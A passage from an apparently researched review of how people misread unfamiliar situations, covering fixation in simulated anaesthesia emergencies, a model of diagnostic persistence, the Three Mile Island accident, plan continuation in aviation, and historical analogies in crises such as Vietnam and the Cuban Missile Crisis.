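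Experts questioned their frames no more than novices did. Questioning made up 32 per cent of the experts' statements about what was happening and 37 per cent of the novices', and both groups mostly elaborated the frame they already had. Experts hedged less, using words such as "maybe" 0.16 times per statement, compared with 0.27 for novices. They also tended to work out what was happening before they proposed any action, while novices mixed the two.

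These findings are tentative because the study had only 11 participants. The differences in hedging (p = 0.085) and order (p = 0.101) were not significant at the usual 0.05 level. The hedging test also treated about 230 statements from these 11 people as independent, so the evidence is weaker than its p-value suggests. A study this small could easily have missed a real difference in questioning, too. Phillips and Battaglia report that experienced people often act to learn more, but participants in this study could only read finished reports and comment on them.

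Two larger tests used 60 people: 20 with no military background, 23 trained novices and 17 officers with field experience. Both were based on real incidents that had misled American forces. In one, an Afghan governor who supported the new government had been meeting America's adversaries. Most American officers thought he had turned against them, but he was trying to improve relations between local factions. The experienced officers considered more explanations than the trained novices (1.4 on average, compared with 0.8), but not significantly more than the people with no military background (1.2). Few people in any group thought of the right explanation.

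The other scenario concerned Serb students in Kosovo, whom American troops had been escorting to college by bus. As the troops withdrew their armoured vehicles in stages, daily ridership fell from 60–80 to 50–60, and then suddenly to 10. In the real incident, the students first told the Americans that they felt unsafe. The commander sent his teams back to find out why, and the students explained that their mothers would not let them go. The Americans had assumed that college students made such decisions themselves.

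Participants did not learn how the incident ended. Five of the 17 experienced officers asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with 3 of the other 43 people. The same number in each group asked whether somebody else was making the decision. Yet only three participants guessed that the families were behind it, and experience made no difference.

Experience therefore seems to improve the questions people ask about an anomaly more than it increases their doubt or their chance of guessing right. Better questions can help people find the right explanation. In an earlier experiment by the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, which Sieck and colleagues took as their model, people started with a false hypothesis about a simulated genetics problem. Those who kept trying to support it never found the answer, while those who set out to explain the unexpected result tended to find it. But experience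 does not guarantee good questions, since 12 of the 17 experienced officers did not ask the obvious one about the buses.

This may not be teachable as a general skill. Phillips and Battaglia describe training in which 10 Marine lieutenants led simulated ambushes, each with a different trap, such as an enemy force larger than expected. Practice with one trap did not help them anticipate the next, even though the terrain and the mission were identical. They improved only when they met the same trap again on different ground. The lieutenants seem to have gained specific fragments of knowledge, which would help in an unprecedented emergency only if they happened to fit the situation.

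*The Question of Questioning* (Lehman, 2024) also reports seven studies of how people come to question a frame, including experiments that prompted people to imagine how the situation could have been different. Other people can also prompt someone to question a frame. For *The social forming of professionals' adaptive performance* (2024), Kaffka, van der Schaaf and colleagues interviewed 20 professionals about difficult problems and observed a work shift in a Dutch intensive care unit. A father there told a nurse that his six-month-old baby was getting more of a pain medicine than an adult normally would. "Oh - I didn't know that," she said, and began to say what was normal. Then she turned the conversation to changing the baby and to the parents' lunch.

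Kaffka and colleagues present this as an example of how a remark can lead a professional to question a frame and adapt. But nobody in the exchange they report checks the dose, which shows that such a remark may change little. They sort speech into the theory's categories, so their study can illustrate the theory but hardly test it.

### Thirty-nine doctors and a blocked tube

In *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* (1992), 10 anaesthesia residents, 10 faculty members and 10 doctors in private practice managed several emergencies on a computer screen. During the session, 63 per cent of them made at least one fixation error, which here meant failing to revise a plan when the signs did not fit it. The rate for any single emergency would be lower. Only 40 per cent correctly diagnosed a severe allergic reaction, and doctors who gathered more information about it were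 right more often.

Rudolph (2003), in *Into the big muddy and out again*, studied a single simulated emergency more closely. Thirty-nine advanced residents each took over the anaesthetic for a computer-controlled mannequin in a fully equipped operating room. The mannequin represented a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out. Her oxygen level began to fall because mucus had partly blocked her breathing tube. The signs also suggested asthma, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant, although some evidence contradicted each of these explanations.

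Rudolph sorted the residents into four patterns. Two stalled, hardly forming a diagnosis or acting on one. Eleven fixated: they kept returning to a favourite diagnosis and often repeated the same treatment. Seventeen jumped from one diagnosis to another without testing any thoroughly, which Rudolph called diagnostic vagabonding. Nine were adaptive, working through the treatments for a diagnosis step by step and moving on when these failed. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) gives the averages for each group.

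| Pattern | Doctors | Diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite | Treatment steps for a diagnosis | Cleared the tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Jumping | 17 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 7 |

Considering more possibilities, the usual advice against fixation, was not enough for the doctors who jumped between diagnoses. They considered more diagnoses than any other group, but none of them cleared the tube. They also outnumbered the fixated doctors. The adaptive group considered slightly fewer diagnoses but took more than twice as many steps to test each one.

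Rudolph derived the four patterns from the same performances that the table describes, so some differences between the groups follow from how she defined them. For instance, she classed doctors as adaptive partly because they tested step by step. Studying a new group of doctors would be a fairer test of whether the pattern predicts success. The emergency was also not unprecedented, since anaesthetists learn about mucus plugs in training. Rudolph attributes the failures to weaknesses in reflection and communication, not in technical knowledge.

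### A model of persistence

Why would some doctors cling to a diagnosis and others drop every one they thought of? Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2007), in *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking*, built a mathematical model in which a single number can make the difference. The simulated doctor has a leading diagnosis with plausibility P, between 0 and 1, and is developing an alternative with plausibility Q. A is the share of the tests and treatments for the leading diagnosis that the doctor has completed. T is 1 if that diagnosis is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and P₀ is its plausibility when it took the lead. With time in minutes, the equations are:

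- Testing: dA/dt = (1 − A)/8
- Evidence so far: C = P₀ + A(T − P₀)
- Weight on the evidence: w = (1 − P)^k
- Plausibility after interpretation: N = wC + (1 − w)
- Updating: dP/dt = (N − P)/2
- Developing the alternative: dQ/dt = m(1 − Q)/4, where m is the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2P

When Q exceeds P, the alternative becomes the leading diagnosis, testing restarts from zero, and the doctor starts developing another alternative. The number k controls how much the doctor's confidence reduces attention to evidence. At k = 0, the doctor always gives the evidence its full weight. As k increases, the doctor relies more on the belief that the current diagnosis is right.

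Suppose a wrong diagnosis started at a plausibility of 0.5 and is still at 0.5 after 4 minutes. The doctor has completed A = 1 − e^(−4/8) = 0.39 of the tests, so the evidence is at C = 0.5 + 0.39 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.30. For a doctor with k = 1, the weight on the evidence is 0.5 and N = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 = 0.65, so belief in the diagnosis rises towards 0.65 even though the evidence is unfavourable. For a doctor with k = 0.2 and the same evidence, the weight is 0.5^0.2 = 0.87 and N = 0.87 × 0.30 + 0.13 = 0.39, so belief falls towards 0.39.

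Each rise in belief lowers the weight on the next piece of evidence, which makes a further rise more likely. At k = 1, the difference N − P simplifies to (1 − P)C, which is never negative, so the doctor cannot lose confidence in a diagnosis whatever the tests show.

In the simulations by Morrison and colleagues, only the fourth diagnosis the doctor considered was correct. At k = 1, the doctor stayed with the first diagnosis for the full 25 minutes. At k = 0.5, the doctor rejected three diagnoses and settled on the fourth. At k = 0.15, the doctor rejected the first three sooner, but also rejected the correct one and carried on. To make the doctor stall, they instead had to make both testing and thinking of alternatives very slow.

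The value of persistence is easiest to see by solving the equations for a first diagnosis that starts at 0.5.

| k | If the diagnosis is wrong | If the diagnosis is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drops it in the third minute | Drops it in the fifth minute |
| 0.5 | Drops it in the fourth minute | Keeps it |
| 1 | Keeps it for all 25 minutes | Keeps it |

The doctor with k = 0 reads the evidence without bias but still abandons the correct diagnosis before half of the tests are done. Tests take time, and no result can count against an alternative until someone tests it. Some stubbornness keeps the doctor on a diagnosis long enough to test it properly. Faster testing can have the same effect. Morrison and colleagues found that, at k = 0.15, the doctor settled on the correct diagnosis if they cut the time constant for testing from 8 minutes to less than 7.

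That argument depends on several assumptions that nobody measured. Morrison and colleagues set the time for testing a belief at 8 minutes to roughly match how much the residents got done. They chose 2 minutes for updating a belief and 4 for developing an alternative because updating should be quicker than testing, and developing an alternative should fall in between. They found no research on exactly how confidence reduces attention to evidence, so they picked a convenient formula. They did not measure k in any doctor, but chose values that reproduced the patterns. The model therefore shows that differences in persistence could produce three of Rudolph's four patterns, but not that they did.

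The value of persistence in the model depends especially on the assumption that an alternative diagnosis gains plausibility simply because the doctor spends time on it, whether or not any evidence supports it. A real doctor might not let an untested idea displace a diagnosis that was steadily gaining support, and would then need less persistence. The model also leaves out colleagues, emotion and the patient's worsening condition, any of which could change how long a doctor can wait.

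The simulation also includes a correct diagnosis and tests that will confirm it. In an unprecedented emergency, the right explanation may be one that nobody thinks of. If every diagnosis in the model is wrong, the doctor with k = 0.5 rejects each in turn and never settles on one. To an observer, this doctor might look much like one who jumps between diagnoses, even though it would be correct to reject them all.

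## Holding on to a wrong explanation or a failing plan

The persistence that helps a doctor test a diagnosis properly can also keep a crew on a wrong explanation for hours, as it did in the control room at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979. The instrument records make it possible to compare what the operators believed with what they could have seen.

### Three Mile Island

Water flowed through the reactor to carry away its heat, and high pressure kept the water from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, connected to the same pipes, held water below a cushion of steam. The operators had no gauge for the water level over the reactor core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that one seemed unnecessary because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation. The staff assumed that if the level in the pressuriser was high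 enough, water covered the core.

Just after 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators normally drew heat from the reactor's water, which now grew hotter and expanded. A relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened to let off the pressure, and the reactor shut itself down. Its fuel still produced about 6 per cent of its former heat, so it still needed cooling. The relief valve should have closed thirteen seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

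A light on the control panel indicated that the power used to open the valve had gone off. The light depended on the command sent to the valve, not its position, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had shut.

Pressure fell as water escaped, while the level in the pressuriser rose. At first it rose because pumps were adding water faster than it was escaping through the valve. About five and a half minutes in, the water in the reactor began to boil, and steam pushed water from the reactor into the pressuriser, so the gauge kept rising while the reactor was losing water.

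The operators' training had taught them to prevent the pressuriser from filling completely with water, which they called "going solid". Without the cushion of steam, pressure is hard to control and can damage the system. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, Edward Frederick, an operator, shut off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He told the presidential commission on the accident that he had believed "we were soon going to have a solid system". The crew also began to drain water out.

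About 32,000 gallons escaped through the valve and the drain in the first 100 minutes. That averages 320 gallons a minute, less than a third of what the emergency pumps had been adding. The commission concluded that the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the operators had left those pumps on.

The crew's explanation was that the valve had shut and the system held plenty of water. They did not spell out what should follow if this were true, but it is easy to work out.

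| Time from start | What the explanation predicted | What the instruments showed | What the crew did or thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 minutes | Pressure rises as the system fills | Pressure fell while the level rose | Trusted the level and cut the injection |
| First 2 hours | The pipe beyond the relief valve cools | Up to 285°F in the pipe | Put it down to leftover heat and an old, slight leak |
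| 11 to 39 minutes | No water escapes into the reactor building | A high-water alarm, then more than 6 feet of water in the sump | Turned off the sump pumps, not knowing where the water came from |
| From 1 hour | The main coolant pumps run smoothly | The pumps shook violently, because they were pumping steam as well as water | Turned them off to protect them |
| About 2 hours | The fuel stays covered and intact | Radiation alarms in the reactor building | Still did not restore the injection |

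The pipe temperature should have been the easiest clue to read. One written procedure listed 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve, and another required the operators to close a backup valve, called the block valve, at 130°F. But the shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings just over 200°F during normal operation, and the logs he reviewed after the accident showed about 198°F. He had a fair reason to discount the high temperature, because a warning that is present on most working days is a poor sign of trouble.

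The crew struggled to pick out other evidence. More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and Craig Faust, the other operator, said the panel "wasn't giving us any useful information". The crew had also found a real fault that had little to do with the leak. Two closed valves had kept emergency water from the steam generators, and Faust opened them after eight minutes. The commission judged that this fault did not significantly affect the outcome, but it took up the crew's attention while they were looking for the main problem.

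The crew could explain most of the discrepancies one at a time, as Joe, the lost student pilot, did with his towns and runways. A single open valve would have explained nearly all of them, but nobody in the room considered them together.

George Kunder, a technical manager, arrived at 4:45 and noticed the main contradiction in the readings. He had never seen the pressuriser level so high with the pressure so low, but he did not find the leak either. On a conference call shortly after 6 a.m., Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, asked whether the block valve was shut. The crew closed it at 6:22. Rogers's question may have prompted them, but Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it. He also testified that the operators closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do.

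The crew kept their explanation even after the leak was stopped. They waited almost another hour before turning the emergency pumps up again, and then ran them for only 18 minutes. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the core may have been out of the water.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

Another crew had faced much the same event 18 months earlier. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. According to the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, the valve opened and closed nine times before it failed. The reactor's water reached boiling point within six minutes, and the pressuriser level rose to its maximum. About 25 minutes later, an operator realised what had happened and closed the block valve. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the event did no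 serious harm.

Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, defends the Pennsylvania crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. His own experience supports him, because his crew also cut back the emergency injection when the pressuriser level was high. When two crews at different plants make the same mistake, their shared training and instruments are a more likely cause than individual weakness. The comparison does not explain why the Davis-Besse crew found the leak in 25 minutes while the Pennsylvania crew needed more than two hours.

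In February 1978, Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. He urged the company to tell plants not to stop the injection too soon. His memo stalled in internal discussion, and the company had sent out no new instructions when the accident happened 13 months later. The operators at Three Mile Island said they had never met such a combination of events, in the plant or in the simulator. Like the pumping station fire for the local crews, it was new to them although people elsewhere already understood it.

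### Three kinds of fixation

*Behind Human Error* (Woods and colleagues, 1994), a study of how people fail in complex systems, counts Three Mile Island among the accidents in which a team appears to have fixated. The book calls a mistake a fixation only if it persists over time. The first assessment is usually reasonable given what people know when they make it, and the error is keeping that assessment as the situation changes and it no longer fits.

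Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described three forms of fixation in 1990:

- In "everything but that", people try one idea after another but never the correct one, so their actions look incoherent.
- In "this and nothing else", they stay with one goal or strategy, and may repeat an action or recheck an instrument even though they can see it isn't helping.
- In "everything is O.K.", they explain away signs that anything is wrong.

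Rudolph's anaesthesia residents showed the first two types. Those who jumped between diagnoses fit "everything but that", and those who kept returning to a favourite diagnosis fit "this and nothing else". The operators at Three Mile Island do not fit any one type. They knew something was badly wrong, but they kept working to stop the pressuriser from filling and treated the hot pipe as normal. The types are useful for spotting fixation as it happens, particularly the first, which an observer could easily mistake for open-mindedness.

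Fixation is more likely in what the psychologist Paul Johnson and colleagues called garden-path problems, where strong early cues point to a plausible wrong answer and weaker, later cues point to the right one. At Three Mile Island, the indicator light and the rising level came within the first minute, while the water in the sump and the shaking pumps came later. People who follow the early cues are using a method that works on most other problems.

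*Behind Human Error* reports that it usually takes someone with a fresh view to break a fixation. This is a reason to bring in someone with a different background, or to have part of a team assess the situation separately. The closing of the block valve is often cited as an example, and it may be one. But Kunder was also a newcomer, and he saw the contradiction without resolving it, whereas Rogers asked about a specific valve that someone could check.

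People can also act well while their explanation is incomplete. In one incident from the same book, a heart surgery patient's blood pressure fell because the patient was mistakenly receiving a large dose of a drug that lowers it. The doctors could not find the cause, but they gave drugs to raise the pressure, which were ideal for counteracting the unnoticed drug. They discovered the mistake only when they went to hang a new bag of medicine beside the others.

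At Three Mile Island, keeping the emergency pumps on would have been a comparable choice. It would have protected the core if there was a leak, but risked filling the system completely with water, or "going solid", if there was not. The operators had learned to fear a solid system more, although it was the lesser danger. After the accident, the industry rewrote its emergency procedures so that operators could protect the core before they had diagnosed the problem.

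### Continuing with the plan

Fixation concerns what people believe is happening. A crew may also understand a situation fairly well but keep following a plan that no longer suits it, which is called plan continuation bias. The standard example is pilots who continue an approach as a storm closes in.

In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 airline accidents in which the crew's behaviour had been a cause, and found that tactical decision errors had contributed to 25 of them. Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, examined those cases and found that crews commonly continued with their original plan when conditions suggested they should do something else, such as abandon a landing and go around. The signs were usually ambiguous or changing.

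Key Dismukes, Benjamin Berman and Loukia Loukopoulos examined 19 airline accidents in *The Limits of Expertise* (2007). One was American Airlines Flight 1420, which reached Little Rock, Arkansas, in June 1999 as a thunderstorm moved over the airport. The crew hurried to land ahead of the storm and continued as the weather worsened. They did not arm the spoilers, the wing panels that help an aircraft stop, and the plane ran off the end of the runway. Eleven people died. Dismukes and colleagues generally concluded that other experienced pilots, knowing only what each crew knew at the time, would have been vulnerable to the same errors.

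Researchers have proposed several causes for plan continuation, and these are easier to judge separately.

The simplest reason people stick with a failing plan is that conditions change gradually. If visibility gets slightly worse every minute, no single minute gives an obvious reason to turn back. Orasanu and Martin add that crews start out expecting to go, so they need substantial evidence to change the plan, and that a costly diversion is hard to justify when the evidence is ambiguous. Past success makes the evidence look even weaker. Pilots who have often landed safely in bad weather, as in parts of Alaska, expect to do so again, and they are usually right.

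Sunk effort would matter if crews continued because they had already spent time and fuel that they cannot get back. Orasanu and Martin ask a related question, whether crews see a diversion as a loss, but do not test it on pilots. Experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to gamble to avoid losses but play safe with gains. Suppose that diverting will certainly delay a flight by two hours, while attempting to land has an even chance of causing no delay or a four-hour delay. The average delay is the same, but people who think of the delay as a loss will tend to prefer the attempt, and may give too little weight to the added danger.

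There is better evidence that people keep to a failing plan when they are near their goal. In a 1999 study, Dale Rhoda and Margita Pawlak of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared aircraft tracks with weather radar around Dallas–Fort Worth airport. Arriving pilots were more likely to fly through heavy storms close to the airport than further out. Unlike accident reports, the radar data included crews who turned away and crews who flew through and landed safely. But a pilot near the runway also has less room to go around a storm, more to do and less time to reconsider, so motivation may not be the only cause.

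Social pressure can come from other pilots, or from employers who want flights on time and fuel saved. Orasanu and Martin judge that such goals often appear to outweigh safety, especially when conditions are ambiguous. Rhoda and Pawlak found that pilots entered storms more often when they were running late or following another aircraft. Lateness suggests pressure, but following another aircraft may not, because that aircraft's safe passage a few minutes earlier is evidence about the storm, although the storm may have changed since.

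### Whether "bias" explains anything

Plan continuation bias doesn't explain why a crew continued if the only sign of the bias is that they continued. *Behind Human Error* makes a similar objection about garden-path problems, attributing the errors to the way certain problems interact with generally useful methods rather than to any particular bias.

Orasanu and Martin point out that one aircraft may land safely in shifting winds and the next may have an accident, even if both crews made the same decision. They identified their four suggested causes of error (ambiguous cues, underestimated risk, conflicting goals and unforeseen consequences) from accidents alone, so each decision was classed as an error because of its outcome before anyone examined it. They leave open whether researchers could recognise the same faults in a flight that ended well, which is part of the wider problem of hindsight.

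The term would explain more if researchers used it to predict which crews will continue. The proposed causes lead to different predictions. If sunk effort matters, a crew ten miles from the runway after ten hours of flying should be more likely to press on than a crew equally near its goal after one hour. If gradual change matters, a crew that sees the current weather all at once should turn back more readily than a crew that has watched it build up. Researchers could test both predictions in simulators by assigning crews at random and holding the danger constant. The radar data already suggest that distance, lateness and the aircraft ahead make a difference, but researchers cannot tell from those data whether pilots were reluctant to change the plan or had good reasons to keep it.

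## Reasoning from historical analogies

Leaders in an international crisis often reason from one past event that seems to resemble the present, which psychologists call analogical reasoning. They do so because they have few cases to draw on. A president may face one or two grave international crises in a term, whereas a fire commander can draw on hundreds of fires and rarely reasons from a single one. Analogical reasoning can lead people to treat a new situation as more like the old one than it is, but it can also help them foresee consequences, because the past case shows how at least one chain of events turned out.

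### From a past case to a present one

Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, divide reasoning by analogy into four steps. A person retrieves a past case, maps its parts onto the present situation, infers something about the present, and checks the inference against what is known. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, many Americans thought of Europe in the 1930s. They mapped Saddam Hussein onto Hitler and Kuwait onto the countries Germany seized first, and inferred that Saddam would attack others unless somebody stopped him. Checking that inference would have meant asking, for example, whether Iraq had anything like Germany's army and industry.

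The first step, retrieving a past case, is especially prone to error. Spellman and Holyoak conclude from earlier experiments that people mostly retrieve cases that superficially resemble the present one. Once they have a case in mind, they compare it more sensibly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that people match things by the roles they play, and prefer to match whole chains of cause and effect rather than isolated similarities. Someone can therefore make a careful comparison with the wrong case. *Personality and Beliefs*, part of a textbook on political psychology, gives the example of President Harry Truman. Stalin reminded him of Tom Pendergast, a Missouri party boss who had taught him that a politician keeps his word, so Truman expected Stalin to keep his.

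In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), Thomas Gilovich tested whether irrelevant similarities to past events can change a decision. Students read about an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour, and said what the United States should do. Some details evoked either the Second World War or Vietnam but had no bearing on the choice. For example, refugees fled in boxcars in one version and in small boats in the other. Students who read the Second World War version recommended more forceful intervention. The crisis was otherwise the same, so these details must have made the difference. However, the students had nothing at stake and no advisers to challenge them.

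People can also map the same analogy in different ways. In January 1991, just after the Gulf War began, Spellman and Holyoak asked 122 students to suppose that Saddam was Hitler and to match the other leaders and countries to those of the Second World War. Many knew too little history to do it. Of the 42 who gave usable answers, 21 matched President George Bush to Roosevelt and the United States to itself in that war, while 13 matched Bush to Churchill and the United States to Britain. Only eight matched a leader to someone from one country and the leader's own country to another.

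In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the war, all accurate but with different emphases. Fifty gave a single clear match for both Bush and the United States, and 44 of these matched Bush to a leader of the country they had matched to the United States. The history they read affected which pair they chose. Among these 44 students, 11 of the 12 whose history stressed Roosevelt and America chose that pair, and 11 of the 13 whose history stressed Churchill and Britain chose that pair.

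The choice between Churchill's Britain and Roosevelt's America could matter a good deal, because Britain was fighting Hitler long before America, which supplied arms and entered the war only after Japan attacked it. Two people could agree that Saddam was like Hitler and still disagree about when to fight. But the experiments measured only how students matched the two wars, so they do not support Spellman and Holyoak's remark that the United States more or less "went to war over an analogy".

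The last two steps fail for simpler reasons. A single case shows that something can happen but not how often, and leaders may never check whether the case fits their situation. According to Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, the historian Ernest May found in 1973 that policymakers tend to rely on the first comparison that comes to mind without testing it.

### Korea and the Vietnam decisions of 1965

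The most detailed study of analogies in foreign policy is by Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*. It concerns President Lyndon Johnson's decisions in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large ground forces to the South. Khong argues that an analogy helps a leader with six tasks:

- defining the situation
- judging what is at stake
- finding a possible response
- estimating its chances of success
- judging whether it is morally right
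- seeing its dangers

Johnson's main analogy was Korea. He believed that the United States had encouraged the communists by withdrawing its troops in 1949, and then had to send them back a year later to save the South. By this analogy, Vietnam was another case of communist aggression in which intervention was right and could succeed, though China might enter the war as it had in Korea. Korea may have appealed to Johnson partly because, like Vietnam, it was a divided country in Asia. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, thought of Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954, and concluded that the Americans would fail too. Ball had worked as a lawyer for the French in those years, so he thought of that defeat more readily than his colleagues did.

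Other scholars think leaders mostly choose analogies to justify what they have already decided. Leaders have a motive to do so, because an analogy can make a decision look better to the public. In three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans, Blair and colleagues described invented foreign policy decisions and varied how the president defended them. Adding a historical analogy raised agreement that the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points on average. Analogies worked better than appeals to intuition and about as well as other reasoned arguments, such as expert advice.

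Khong tested the rival view by comparing what officials said in public with what they said in private, where they had less need to persuade voters. He also asked whether the analogies could explain both Johnson's decision to fight and the particular option he chose. Johnson increased the bombing and troop numbers gradually and rejected heavier attacks. The Korean War analogy can explain the intervention. It can also explain the restraint, because China had entered that war as American forces approached its border.

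This second test is more convincing, because officials also use analogies in private to win over colleagues, but it isn't conclusive. China bordered North Vietnam, so Johnson could have feared its intervention without thinking of Korea, and a middle course also suited him in domestic politics. Khong's evidence shows that the Korean analogy fits the decisions closely, but it is weaker evidence that Johnson would have decided differently without it.

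### Why new situations bring old ones to mind

David Patrick Houghton argued in 1996 that leaders use historical analogies even when a situation seems so new that no past case should look relevant. His example was the Iran hostage crisis, which many American officials considered unique. *U.S. Foreign Policy and the Iran Hostage Crisis* (Lynch, 2002), a review of Houghton's later book on the crisis, quotes the book's central question of how people reason about a problem that "seems almost entirely novel in character".

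In November 1979, radical students seized the US embassy in Tehran and took 66 Americans captive. Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, refused to release them. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, remembered the *Pueblo*, an American ship whose crew North Korea had captured in 1968 and released after negotiations, and he advised patience. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, remembered the Israeli raid that freed hostages at Entebbe airport in Uganda in 1976, and he favoured a rescue. President Jimmy Carter tried diplomacy first and then ordered a rescue mission, which failed.

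Both men had personal connections to the cases they cited. Vance had gone to South Korea as a presidential envoy during the *Pueblo* crisis, and Brzezinski had been in Israel while the raid was being planned and had discussed a rescue with officials there. Houghton's *Explaining the origins of the Iran hostage crisis* (2006) argues that the hostage takers also had an analogy in mind. They feared "another 1953", the year American and British intelligence helped overthrow Iran's elected leader.

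Even a new crisis has familiar parts, as the pumping station fire did. Governments had negotiated for captives before, and soldiers had rescued them. Each adviser recalled a case that resembled the part he thought he could act on. But the unfamiliar parts may decide the outcome. At Entebbe, the Israelis could land close to the hostages, whereas the embassy in Tehran stood in the middle of a large, hostile city far from the sea.

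Analogies may also attract more attention than their frequency justifies, because a striking comparison is easier to notice in a transcript than a plain statement such as "if we do this, they will do that". *Personality and Beliefs* reports that Marijke Breuning found that senators in the US Senate's 1950 debate on foreign aid reasoned more from general rules and causes than from past cases, though that debate was not an emergency.

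### The Cuban Missile Crisis

President John F. Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He secretly taped many of his meetings with his advisers, the ExComm, so historians can follow how the group's views changed. Tierney used the tapes in *Pearl Harbor in Reverse* (2007) to trace the analogies that Kennedy and his advisers drew.

| Past case | Who used it | Conclusion for Cuba |
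|---|---|---|
| Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, 1941 | CIA director John McCone, George Ball, then both Kennedys | Do not strike without warning |
| Concessions to Hitler at Munich, 1938 | General Curtis LeMay | A blockade is too weak |
| The Suez and Hungarian crises, 1956 | President Kennedy | An attack on Cuba may cost the West Berlin |
| The outbreak of war in 1914 | President Kennedy and his brother Robert | Avoid steps that could lead to a war nobody intends |

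At first the group broadly favoured a surprise air strike. That evening General Marshall Carter, the CIA's deputy director, said the thought of another Pearl Harbor frightened him because of what might follow, and added, "This isn't the end; this is the beginning, I think." He used the analogy to predict escalation. McCone and Ball soon used it to make the moral argument that a surprise attack would disgrace the United States.

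In the discussion on 18 October, the participants combined the Pearl Harbor analogy with step-by-step prediction. Kennedy worried that if he warned the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviets might hide the missiles in the woods. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, replied that the Americans could probably keep track of them. Kennedy then worried that Khrushchev would answer a warning by threatening Berlin. Ball said that to "strike without warning is like Pearl Harbor", and Kennedy began to favour a warning. He now said that Khrushchev was going to take Berlin anyway.

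Nobody had told Kennedy anything new about Berlin in between. The moral argument seems to have changed which risks he would accept and led him to adjust his prediction to match. When a general suggested attacking on a Sunday, the day of the week when Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor, Kennedy remarked that "Sunday has historic disadvantages". By the end of the meeting, the remaining options were a blockade or an air strike after a warning.

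*Cold war crisis in Camelot*, in Times Higher Education, quotes a recording of Kennedy setting out the problem for his military chiefs on 19 October. He said that if the United States did nothing, the missiles would pressure it and damage its prestige. If it attacked, the Soviets could take Berlin, just as they had crushed Hungary's uprising while Britain and France were attacking Egypt over Suez. The allies would then blame "the trigger-happy Americans who lost Berlin". Kennedy used the past case to forecast one possible result of an attack. He compared the consequences of his options, but without the probabilities that an expected-value calculation needs.

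Tierney concludes that the Pearl Harbor analogy was enough on its own to rule out a surprise strike. The timing of Kennedy's change of mind supports this, but he also had practical reasons. University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4* notes that commanders could not promise to destroy every site before the Soviets fired some of the missiles, and that the CIA had not found them all. On 22 October, the day he announced the blockade, Kennedy cited both the analogy and the practical concern, saying that a strike would have brought "all the difficulties of Pearl Harbor and not have finished the job".

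The tapes also contradict Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, in which he presented himself as an early opponent of an attack. On the first day he urged an invasion and wondered aloud about staging a pretext, to "sink the Maine again or something", a reference to the warship whose loss preceded the Spanish-American War. He also wrote that the advisers spent more of the first five days on the morality of a surprise attack than on anything else, which History News Network calls completely untrue. Tierney counts only about a dozen mentions of Pearl Harbor in a week.

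That makes the evidence about 1914 less secure, because the best-known account comes from the same memoir. A few months before the crisis, Kennedy had read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of the miscalculations that led to the First World War. According to the National Endowment for the Humanities' *the dramatist*, he talked about that war with his brother and two aides on the evening of 26 October. He had chosen the blockade by then, so the analogy can at most have influenced how he managed it. The lesson was sound, but the Americans could not use it to work out which accident to fear, and they did not know that the Soviet submarine B-59, near the blockade, carried a nuclear torpedo.

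Most analogies disappeared from the ExComm's discussions after 22 October. Tierney argues that the advisers had come to see the crisis as unique and no longer needed the past to make sense of it. If so, people rely on analogies most when they know little about the situation, which would help explain Houghton's finding. But the advisers' task had also changed, since they had settled on a blockade and were now dealing with particular ships and messages.

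### Listing likenesses and differences

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught officials at Harvard how to use history. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they proposed that before relying on an analogy, a leader should separate what is known about the present situation from what is unclear and what is presumed, and then write down how the past case is like the present one and how it differs. The Foreign Service Journal (2013) recommends the book and includes similar questions about how Kosovo was like Syria and how it differed.

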